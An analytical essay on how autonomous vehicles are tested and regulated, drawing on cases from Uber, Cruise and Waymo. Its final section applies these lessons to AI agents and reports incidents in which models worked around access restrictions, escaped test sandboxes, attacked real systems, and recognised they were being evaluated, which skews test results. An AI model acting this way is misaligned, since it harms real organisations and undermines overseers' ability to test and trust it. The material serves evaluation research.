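A track test lasts a few days, but a car in a pilot zone may drive for years. In return for sharing its streets, the public mainly gets reports on that driving. California's best-known report covered disengagements, times when a test vehicle left self-driving mode because its technology failed or the driver had to take over for safety. From the mid-2010s, companies had to submit their total disengagements and test mileage every year. Journalists then ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

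The rankings meant little because companies could decide for themselves which disengagements safety had required. Apple's figures for 2018 averaged one disengagement every 1.1 miles. In the middle of that year it began to count only "important" disengagements, which occurred about once every 2,000 miles. Improvements to its cars could not explain a difference that large.

The following year Baidu ranked first, with six disengagements in 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo had one every 13,219 miles, over 1.45 million miles. Even if both companies had counted disengagements the same way, six are too few to support the ranking. The 95% confidence interval for Baidu runs from about one every 8,300 miles to one every 49,000, so its true rate could easily have been worse than Waymo's.

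Companies also tested on different streets. One could improve its score by keeping to quiet suburban roads, and would look worse if it sent its cars into the worst traffic in San Francisco, where it would learn most. The measure also gave safety drivers a dangerous incentive to wait a little longer before grabbing the wheel, because fewer takeovers made their employer look better. Once cars had no driver to take over, the figure became useless, though this was when the public most wanted it. Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, publicly criticised the measure in 2020.

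The April 2026 rules replaced it. Companies must now report system failures, hard braking and vehicle immobilisations, in which a car gets stuck, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. They must also report the miles driven. These measures depend less on how nervous a driver is, and they still work when the car is empty. They are still not fully comparable between fleets, because hard braking may be the right response to a child in the road, and a fleet in dense traffic will do more of it. But an outsider can see whether the same fleet, in the same city, gets stuck more often after a software update.

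### The federal crash order

Crashes are easier to define than takeovers. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, ordered 108 companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. NHTSA wanted to spot defects early, and said the reports can reveal patterns across many crashes that a single investigation would miss.

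The reports filed under the order also helped outsiders. The insurers' institute used them to check Waymo's claims, including those about Phoenix, where state rules alone would have given it almost no information. But the order does not require companies to report their mileage, so outsiders cannot run the same check on a company that keeps its mileage private.

NHTSA has changed the order repeatedly. A 2023 amendment gave companies five days to report less serious crashes and revised the definition of "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The definition matters because a system may switch itself off a moment before impact, and a company might then argue that a human was driving. Another amendment, which took effect in June 2025, exempted companies from reporting AV crashes with only trivial damage, among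 other changes. NHTSA said the amendment would reduce the reporting burden and focus on safety-critical information.

Excluding minor scrapes is reasonable if the aim is to find dangerous defects, but it makes the number of reports before and after June 2025 hard to compare. The number fell partly because operators had to report fewer kinds of incidents.

The order also depends on a routine approval that American agencies need before they can collect information from companies. Early in 2026, NHTSA asked for a three-year "extension" of a "currently approved" collection. In a later notice, *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, it asked instead for a "reinstatement" of a "previously approved" one, the usual wording once an approval has expired. Consumer Reports urged the agency to keep reporting mandatory in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.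 The country's best public record of AV crashes should probably not depend on an approval that needs renewing every three years.

### What San Francisco could see, and what Beijing could do

In June 2022 the state's utilities commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, and the company's cars began to stop in the street for no obvious reason. Neither crash reports nor disengagement reports covered these stops, because the cars hadn't crashed and had no driver to disengage them. So the city's transport staff made their own list from emergency calls, social media and reports by transit workers. They counted 92 unplanned stops by Cruise cars between late May and December 2022, mostly on streets with public transport. By August 2023 the fire department had logged 55 cases of robotaxis getting in its way.

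The list was certainly incomplete, and the city had no mileage figures from which to calculate a rate. It was still the best evidence available on a question that affected people waiting for buses and ambulances. State law gave the city no say over the permits, so its officials asked the commission for a slower expansion and better data. On 10 August 2023 the commissioners voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. The dissenting commissioner wanted more information first.

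Eight days later the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet after new collisions, and in October it suspended the company's driverless permits after a pedestrian was badly hurt. In its list, the city had identified a different fault, immobilised vehicles, and had not predicted that crash. The state began to measure immobilisations systematically only when it made them reportable. The state still issues the permits, but the 2026 rules also let local officials keep AVs out of an area during an emergency, as *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports.

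Britain's 2024 act, by contrast, requires a company that wants to run a taxi-like pilot to get the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, so a city with a list like San Francisco's could refuse.

In Beijing's demonstration zone, the city government opens the roads, issues the permits, equips the streets with sensors and can punish companies for unapproved testing or for failing to appoint qualified safety operators. Unlike San Francisco's government, it could respond to cars blocking buses without petitioning anyone. The zone opened in September 2020 and has grown from two roads to 600 square kilometres, according to Hao (2025), in *City drives forward development of autonomous vehicle technology*, and the city has planned to extend it to about 3,000. The city did not allow expressway tests with nobody in the driver's seat until January 2025, after trials with safety officers there.

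The public mostly sees totals. By July 2026 the city had issued more than 1,500 test licences and the cars had covered over 65 million kilometres of "safe testing mileage", according to Internet Info Agency (2026). That is about 40 million miles, enough to estimate injury rates fairly well if crash counts were published with it. The city also has a stake in the total. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing to Speed up Expansion of Autonomous Driving Demonstration Zone* describes a proposal to pay companies 6 yuan per test kilometre for driverless street cleaning, deliveries and similar services, up to 3 million yuan a year each. A company could earn the maximum by driving 500,000 kilometres on easy routes.

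Singapore's LTA has the same powers as Beijing and has begun to publish incidents as well as distance driven. In November 2026 a Grab vehicle testing a new route in Punggol nearly hit a girl at a crossing, and LTA told the company to narrow its testing. A video of the near miss had by then drawn more than 260,000 views on Facebook (Chen, 2026, *AV on trial in Punggol nearly hits girl*). LTA would have received the black-box data anyway, but it is hard to know whether it would have acted as quickly, or told anyone, without the video.

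## What the tests caught and what they missed

The near miss in Punggol became public because somebody filmed it. Outsiders rarely see the faults that occur on a test track, and only a few faults caught there are publicly known.

### The catches on record

Most of the entries come from universities. On a simulated copy of Mcity, researchers found the fault that left Autoware stuck in a roundabout. At GoMentum, a car running Apollo hit a dummy that paused while crossing. In Shanghai, engineers found that a method for sharing an intersection had worked well in simulation but could leave a real car stopped in the middle. None of this software belonged to a customer who had rented the track.

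Britain's VENTURER trials, held mostly in the south-west of England, were among the first three AV projects that the UK government funded. *A Connected Autonomous Vehicle Testbed*, by Kent, Richards and colleagues, reports lessons about running the trials rather than a list of faults. Checking that the system worked took an extremely long time. For studying how people respond to AVs, a car that did the same thing every time was far more useful than one with novel manoeuvres. But engineers want to keep changing the software, so the team suggested that these experiments and technical development might need to be separate projects. This advice is useful to anyone planning a public trial, but it won't help other developers find bugs.

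Companies that rent a track generally keep their findings private. A sensible developer that finds a dangerous fault at the American Center for Mobility will fix it without telling anyone. If developers found a fault worth fixing on one in ten of the 229 days the site was booked in 2025, the site helped catch more than 20 faults that year that the public never heard about. Outsiders cannot tell whether the real rate is one day in ten or one in a hundred.

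Failures on the street are much better documented than failures on test tracks, because police, regulators and passers-by record them. Comparing the two lists therefore understates how many faults the tracks catch, making it look like almost none. Working out the actual share would require the companies' own records.

Secrecy also means that each developer has to discover the same hard cases separately, sometimes by failing at them. A site could publish the situation that caused trouble without naming the customer. But with only a few customers, people in the industry might guess which one it was, and a company that has paid to find a hard case may prefer to keep the advantage.

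### Uber's 50,000 trips

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any marked crossing. A safety driver was at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

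The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

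Even then the car did not brake. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any hard braking, in case of a false alarm, and at that speed a car covers about 19 metres in a second. By then the car could not avoid a crash within the braking limit Uber had set, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

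Uber had plenty of opportunities to find all this. It had a private track in Pittsburgh, and it trained its safety drivers on a closed course where motorised dummies played jaywalkers. The drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road. Yet Uber had not designed its software to handle jaywalking.

Uber's cars had also driven that route about 50,000 times. By the 3/n rule, even 50,000 trips without hitting a pedestrian would show only that the rate was below about one in 17,000 trips, and a driver was there to intervene. Uber's earlier incidents gave little warning, since another vehicle hit the Uber in 33 of the 37 that the NTSB counted.

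Testing on a public track could have revealed the fault cheaply. After the crash, Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars for insurers, staged the same situation on a closed course, with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. The Michigan centre earns at most about $11,000 per booked day, so with wages for eight people, a day of 25 runs like the one at GoMentum might cost about $20,000.

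The details of the test would have mattered, however. Uber's software could sometimes predict that a person would cross mid-block if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, so the car might have passed a test with a plain dummy walking alone in good light. A bicycle would have made the test much harder, but a tester would have had to think of adding one, or at least of varying what the dummies carried.

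No track test would have revealed that the safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed poor oversight by Uber and Arizona among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras in the cars filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, even though they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in the checks they did make between April 2017 and February 2018. Watching ten minutes of video a week for each of the 254 drivers in Tempe would have taken about 42 hours a week, roughly one full-time job.

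### Cruise's second movement

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), the software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the robotaxi began to pull over while she was pinned underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent, the engineering consultancy Cruise hired to find the cause, identified three errors. The car lost track of where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. It was already in the lane next to the kerb, so it had little reason to pull over. Fox Business also reports that one camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, and that the software briefly detected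 them but did not identify them as part of a person. Exponent judged that a human driver would have done better.

Pulling over after a minor scrape is normally good behaviour because it clears the lane, and San Francisco had spent a year complaining about Cruise cars that stopped in the street. A tester with a checklist could have staged a scrape, seen the car pull over and recorded a pass.

Many test cases also end as soon as the car touches the dummy, because a collision counts as a failure. A tester would have had to let the run continue with a dummy in front of the car, beside it or partly beneath it. This costs slightly more than an ordinary pedestrian test, since it damages dummies and perhaps sensors, but any public track could do it.

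Finding the fault might still have taken many runs. Suppose that each of the three errors occurred independently in one run out of five, and that the car dragged the dummy only when all three coincided. That would happen on average once in 125 runs, so a team doing 25 runs a day would need about 15 days, or $300,000, to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester could save most of that money by looking for the individual errors instead, because a car that loses track of a dummy beneath it has already failed, whether or not it then drives off.

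The later failures were in how people at Cruise reported the crash. Cruise shared a video with officials the next morning, but in early communications it told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. California's DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash, as Cruise acknowledged.

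Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators. In January 2024 a judge at the state's utilities commission ordered Cruise to attach the firm's report to a settlement motion, and Cruise gave notice that it had made the report public. The report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length. But Smith (2024), a legal scholar, noticed that it contains nothing about the internal discussions of General Motors, Cruise's owner, which was also a client of the law firm.

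### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation in response the next month, according to Michigan Public (2025).

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the problem to two features that each make sense alone. One makes the car move if it is holding up a bus or another priority vehicle. The other predicts what nearby road users intend to do. An August 2025 release changed the prediction method, and the software began to classify cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking another road user. The first feature then made them drive on.

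Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. The company rolled out a fix between 5 and 17 November and recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas (Austin ISD), could track the problem unusually well because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. It counted 19 violations by late November, about 1.5 a week. The district complained that five of them came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have received the fix yet, since the rollout took until 17 November. But violations continued into January, when the total reached 24.

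In between, the district ran what amounted to a public track test. It offered Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). Waymo brought two cars, and the test lasted four hours. Afterwards, Waymo's cars committed another two or three violations.

A short test like this can easily miss a fault. If a car wrongly passes one bus in ten, 25 runs have a 93% chance of revealing it. If it passes one in 100, the chance is only 22%. A parking lot also lacks the surrounding traffic that might cause a car to classify itself as an obstruction. Simulation suits this problem better, because Waymo could run thousands of bus encounters on every new release and use real buses to check the simulator.

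Tests in the parking lot could not have revealed what went wrong on 12 January 2026 either. That morning a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading children. It then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). To find this weakness, testers would have had to test the assistants too, for example by mixing pictures of staged buses into their normal requests, which would cost almost nothing.

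The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) is too strong, because the NTSB has so far published only preliminary facts. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

In January, Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers were (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). Human drivers do often pass school buses illegally. Five passed the same bus on 12 January, and Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year.

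That is about 190 per school week, so Waymo's 1.5 a week came to about 0.8% of the total. Austin has roughly a million residents. If they drive as much as average Americans, 0.8% of their driving is about 1.4 million miles a week. NHTSA put Waymo's mileage that autumn at about two million a week across all its cities, so its cars probably drove less than 1.4 million in Austin. That means they probably passed school buses illegally more often per mile during those weeks than the city's human drivers did. Peña may have been thinking of collisions. There were none, but two dozen incidents are too few to say much about how often they would happen.

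In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the rollout (Reuters, in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The period after the fix was also much longer than the period before it, so this alone doesn't show that the fix failed. For example, if 60% of the incidents came afterwards and were spread over the following year, the weekly rate during term fell by about two-thirds. If that 60% had all happened by March, after which Waymo says it received no more citations, the rate barely fell.

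Outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth, because the regulator has disclosed only "a large number of reported incidents", not the total, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. Confidential findings are therefore a problem beyond companies that rent tracks.

### Closed freeways, floods and a power cut

In Phoenix, one Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to the cars either failing to recognise the construction zone or giving too much priority to avoiding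 other freeway hazards.

Waymo found these cases through its own reviews, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began returning to freeways on 25 June with updated software. By late November it had issued another recall, of 4,488 vehicles, after its cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that Waymo had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways.

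A public track with a stretch of motorway could cheaply recreate this kind of closure with cones and signs, and a team could move the cones to try several layouts a day. If the seven cars in May all met the same closure, tests on a copy of it would probably have exposed the fault within a few runs. But road crews close lanes in many different ways, including at dusk, on bends and next to stopped lorries, and Waymo's second recall suggests that its first repair did not cover enough of them.

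Waymo issued a separate recall in May because its vehicles might slow down without stopping when they detected a flooded lane on a faster road, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The June recall was the company's second in just over a month, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). Testers had thought of flooding long before, since Singapore's CETRAN circuit has had a flood zone since 2017. But the circuit covers only two hectares, which leaves little room for the higher speeds at which this fault appeared, and a planner who checks only whether a site has a flood zone could easily miss that limit.

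During the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, many Waymos blocked streets and the company had to suspend its service, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Anyone in the city could see the blocked streets.

Testers could switch off a track's traffic lights and find that a single car copes perfectly well. It might stop at the dark junction, ask a remote assistant for advice, get an answer in 30 seconds and drive on. But if 800 cars ask at once and 40 assistants are on duty, the assistants can answer only 80 requests a minute, so the last car waits ten minutes. By then the first cars have reached the next dark junction and asked again. Track tests with one car, or even five, would not reveal this queue. Waymo could have looked for it by sending its assistants hundreds of simulated requests at once, which would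 have cost a shift's wages.

### Five kinds of miss

These cases and a few others fall into five groups, though some belong in more than one.

| Kind of miss | Cases | Cheapest test likely to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Situation missing from the scenario list | Uber and the woman with a bicycle; Waymo and fast flooded roads; Cruise and an articulated bus | Track days with varied props, speeds and light |
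| Behaviour after a first failure | Cruise dragging the woman; Uber's car not braking to soften the crash | Continue the run after the mistake |
| Dealings with police, fire crews, schools and road workers | School buses; closed freeways; fire scenes | Staged scenes with real crews and vehicles |
| Faults that appear only in large fleets | San Francisco's power cut; 20 stranded Cruise cars | Simulated fleet and a drill for remote staff |
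| The company's own supervision | Uber's drivers; Waymo's assistant; Cruise's disclosures | Unannounced checks on staff |

The articulated bus, the fire scenes and the stranded cars come from IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an essay by a former senior safety adviser to NHTSA. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise said its software had guessed the position of the back of the bus from the dimensions of a normal bus, and had rejected the lidar readings that showed where it actually was. A short test might have revealed this, but only if it used an articulated bus.

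Cruise cars also drove through active firefighting scenes and over fallen power lines, and one firefighter had to break a car's window to get it out of the way. Waymo had similar problems. Fire crews do not follow the highway code at a fire. They park across lanes, lay hoses and wave people through red lights, and they are too busy to work out what a robotaxi will do. A track can stage a fire scene realistically if the local fire department is willing to spend a day there, and the crews would learn from it too.

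The stranded cars were 20 Cruise vehicles that lost their connection to the remote operations centre and caused a large traffic jam. Each presumably did what its designers intended and stopped when it could not continue safely. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for one car on a wide street, but not for 20 at the same junction.

A conventional public track is well suited to testing three of the five groups: missing situations, behaviour after a first failure, and dealings with crews and schools. Even for these, the site's staff have to plan for more than the driving itself. Mcity's 14 scenarios cover ordinary traffic, such as turns, crossings and cut-ins, and include neither a school bus nor a fire engine. Leaving them out is defensible for a basic licensing test, but a car could pass all 14 scenarios and still drive over a fire hose.

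Finding fleet faults and poor supervision requires testing the company rather than the car. A track operator normally has no access to a customer's remote assistants or its videos of safety drivers, so someone with more authority, probably the regulator, would have to ask for that access.

### How much of this is hindsight?

Before a crash, the situation that causes it is one of thousands of odd ones that a team might test. It looks like an obvious test only after an investigator has explained the crash. A team that listed 1,000 such situations and spent one day on each would need about four years and, at $20,000 a day, $20 million. It would then have to start again, because the software would have changed many times. The IEEE Spectrum essay says that a car that handles a street well in the morning may handle it differently in the evening, possibly because of the angle of the sun, so even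 a test of the right scenario might miss the fault if it were run at noon.

The street failures are also a biased sample, because they are the few that testing missed. Outsiders see little of the faults that Waymo's engineers caught in testing. Waymo's injury record is far better than that of human drivers, which would be hard to explain if its testing missed most of the important faults.

Some details of these failures were foreseeable only in hindsight. Nobody could reasonably have demanded that Cruise rehearse a collision in which another car throws a pedestrian under a Cruise car. It also isn't obvious that changing how a car predicts other road users' intentions would make it drive past school buses.

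Unpredictability is a weak defence for Uber, which had dummies playing jaywalkers on a closed course. It is also weak for the power cut and the roadworks, because any local driver could have listed both as things that happen in cities. The company could have tested for them without predicting the date or the street. Cruise could have adopted a general rule that after hitting a person the car stays still until it has located the person, and tested that rule without imagining the exact crash.

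Planning tests by kind of situation also avoids most of the expense. A site that cannot afford to stage 1,000 situations can still reserve a share of its days for each kind, and change the specific situations from month to month so that developers cannot prepare for one version.

Three groups of problems recur often enough to deserve that share from the beginning. Both of the largest American robotaxi companies have had trouble with emergency crews, school buses and road workers in several cities, and San Francisco's fire department alone logged dozens of cases. Supervision failed at all three companies, in three different jobs: watching the road, answering queries from a car and informing a regulator. There are fewer examples of fleet faults, but they become more likely as fleets grow, and one can block many streets at once.

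The evidence on behaviour after a first failure is thinner, since it comes mainly from two crashes. A site should still test for it, because doing so takes little extra work. If a car has already hit the dummy, testers can simply let it run for another 30 seconds.

Cars will also keep meeting situations that the tests left out, and it is hard to say which will matter next. Testers can respond by varying the props and collecting hard cases from the street as soon as anyone reports them. Austin's bus cameras and San Francisco's list of stopped cars were both good sources of such cases from outside the test sites.

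Fixes need their own tests. Waymo put its school bus fix into service "following successful validation" and updated its software for freeway construction zones, but more incidents followed in both cases. By then everybody knew which situations to test, without needing hindsight. An outside tester could have staged 20 bus stops or lane closures that Waymo had not seen and published the number of failures. This would have revealed little confidential information, because Waymo had already described both faults in public recall filings.

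## Which lessons carry over from vehicles to AI agents

An autonomous vehicle does the same job every day, even on unusual streets, while an AI agent may pay invoices in the morning and repair a database in the afternoon. Only some of what vehicle testers learned depends on the job staying the same.

### Limits of use

Liu and colleagues could test Autoware fairly because they could describe in one sentence the conditions it was designed for (its operational design domain). Nobody can write such a description for a general-purpose agent, because its users decide what it does. The lesson of testing a system within its intended conditions therefore doesn't carry over to the AI model on its own.

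Setting limits of use still works for an agent with a particular job. A small firm that wants an agent to book travel and pay invoices can limit it to one inbox, two airlines, a list of known suppliers and £2,000 a payment, and a tester can then write scenarios within those limits. Medicines are probably a better model than cars for setting such limits. Regulators approve a drug for a stated illness, on evidence about that illness, even though doctors may often prescribe it for others. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* draws on eight case studies of testing in other fields.

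Somebody also has to enforce the limits, because agents sometimes look for ways around them, unlike a car with a permit for one district. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models working around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and using URL-shortening services to get past limits in their web-fetching tool.

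*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) covers cars and software agents in one framework, which helps to describe this failure. It separates transient goals that an agent completes, such as answering a message, from invariant goals that it must respect the whole time, such as keeping a bank balance positive. In Anthropic's cases, the models pursued a transient goal at the expense of an invariant one. The firm should therefore have its bank refuse payments above £2,000, as well as telling the agent not to make them.

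### Human error rates

Waymo can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers because police and insurers have counted crashes for decades. A similar benchmark is harder to find for AI agents that do clerical work, because few firms count how often a clerk makes an error such as paying a hotel twice, and those that do have little reason to publish the figure.

A test facility could collect some of this data itself by giving people the same tasks as the agent. Suppose clerks mishandle 2% of invoices. Measuring that rate to within 20% of its value requires observing about 96 errors, so the clerks would have to process about 4,800 invoices. At three minutes per invoice, this would take one person 240 hours, or six working weeks.

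Rare errors are much harder to measure. If clerks send one payment in 10,000 to a fraudster, measuring that rate with the same precision takes 960,000 invoices and about 25 years of one person's work. The tester could make forged invoices more common and correct for the higher rate afterwards, as Liu and colleagues did with dangerous driving, but a clerk who has already seen three forgeries that morning will check for the next one more carefully.

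This lesson from vehicles therefore applies less well to agents. A facility can compare agents with people on everyday mistakes, but for rare and expensive ones it will usually need a standard based on the loss a firm can bear. A firm that pays 5,000 invoices a year and could tolerate paying a fraudster once every ten years needs an agent that makes this mistake on fewer than one in 50,000 invoices. By the 3/n rule, showing that the agent meets this standard takes 150,000 runs without a failure.

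### Real websites

A closed track has a fence to keep the public out of the test. In 2026 the equivalent for AI agents failed several times.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, according to The Decoder, a model published a package with hidden code to PyPI, a public library of Python software. A security company's scanner installed the package, the code stole the company's credentials, and the model used them to get into more systems.

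The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 36%. The rate doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the testers had asked the model to hack something and had switched off its usual safeguards.

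The incidents Anthropic reported in October were milder, but some occurred outside hacking tests. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Some cases involved sites run by US federal, state and local agencies. One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal but cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards stop such behaviour.

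Early tests of AI agents, like those of cars, belong in a closed environment, but agents are harder to contain. Track staff notice at once when a car leaves the track, whereas one of the four hacking incidents happened in January 2026 and Anthropic did not find it until August. To look for others, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. An agent that is better at hacking is also better at escaping, while improving a car does not help it get through a fence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape from a sealed test environment.

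Cutting the connection can make a task impossible, as when an agent has to book a flight but cannot reach an airline, and impossible tasks seem to encourage this kind of behaviour. In many of the October cases, Claude's task was ambiguous or impossible. Anthropic now asks outside testers who assess the hacking abilities of its pre-release models to confirm beforehand that each challenge is solvable.

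This strengthens the case for replica services. With a working copy of the airline's site, the agent can finish the job without using the real one. The tester can also let the run continue after a mistake, which someone should have done when testing Cruise's cars. For example, the firm would want to know whether an agent that has paid a forged invoice then reports the error, ignores it or pays the next one too.

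Replicas need to be built carefully. In one of the hacking incidents, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, so the agent could easily confuse the two. A replica will also lack some of the oddities of a live site, just as Mcity lacks school buses. At some point an agent has to use the real internet, preferably with a monitor that can stop it.

### When the software recognises the test

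Most cars cannot detect that they are on a test track, but some Volkswagens could detect an emissions test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in the company's diesel cars did this using signals such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and the air pressure. The software then turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

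Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by fitting cars with measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads, whereas more laboratory tests would have given the same wrong result.

Volkswagen wrote its software to cheat, but AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Recent models' output often raises the possibility that they are being tested. Help Net Security reported that this happened more often with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, than with other recent Claude models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document published with the model that month, also found more signs that the model could tell when it was being evaluated. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 had considered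 that it might be in a test of its behaviour.

To see what this does to a measured failure rate, let *s* be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test. Let *a* be its failure rate when it does and *b* its failure rate when it does not. Then:

- Overall failure rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose the model fails 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. These rates, and the 5% in the second row, are invented.

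| Setting | Runs in which the model suspects a test | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 96% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary use | 5% | 9.6% |

The test makes the agent look seven times as reliable as it is, and more runs would only make the 1.4% more precise.

A tester could count only the runs in which the model never mentioned suspecting a test, but 1,000 runs would contain only 40 of them. If none of the 40 failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 7.5%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 runs were usable and none failed. The model might also have suspected a test in some of those 40 runs without writing it down.

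Counts of voiced suspicion are also hard to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports an increase of about 30% in voiced suspicion over Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mostly to the newer model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently.

Suspecting that it is in a simulation can also make a model behave worse. In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 first reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the organisations vouching for the websites' identity and partly because the calendar showed 2026. An agent that made this mistake in ordinary use could do real damage.

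Mistaken belief is only part of the explanation, however. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK institute could not tell when the agent in its own test had understood that its actions were real.

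A pass is weaker evidence for an agent than for most cars, because an agent may be able to tell that it is being tested. A failure is still worth investigating. Comparing test results with ordinary driving exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, and somebody has to make the same comparison for agents. The comparison matters more when a test uses replica services, because a replica that looks slightly wrong gives the agent another clue that it is in a test.

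### Copies and leaks

The lesson that test time is scarce mostly doesn't carry over from vehicles to agents. The firm with the invoices would be satisfied with 150,000 runs, which would take more than 16 years at the GoMentum team's rate of 25 a day. A tester with 1,000 copies of a software environment, at ten minutes a run, could finish them in 25 hours.

Testing many copies of an agent at once still has limits. Sifakis wants safety-critical systems to fail no more than about once in 100 million hours. Showing that would take 300 million hours without a failure, or more than three years with 10,000 copies running day and night. The copies also have to face tests that differ in ways that matter, because 10,000 tests with the same forged invoice are weak evidence of how an agent would handle a different one.

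Test tasks that are easy to copy can also easily leak into a model's training data, and the model may then pass because it has learned the answers. Suppose an agent can really do 80% of the tasks in a set of 1,000, but 300 of them have leaked and it now passes all of those. Its score rises to 86%, and its apparent failure rate falls from 20% to 14%. Even a check on 200 new tasks might not reveal the leak, because the result would have a margin of error of more than five percentage points.

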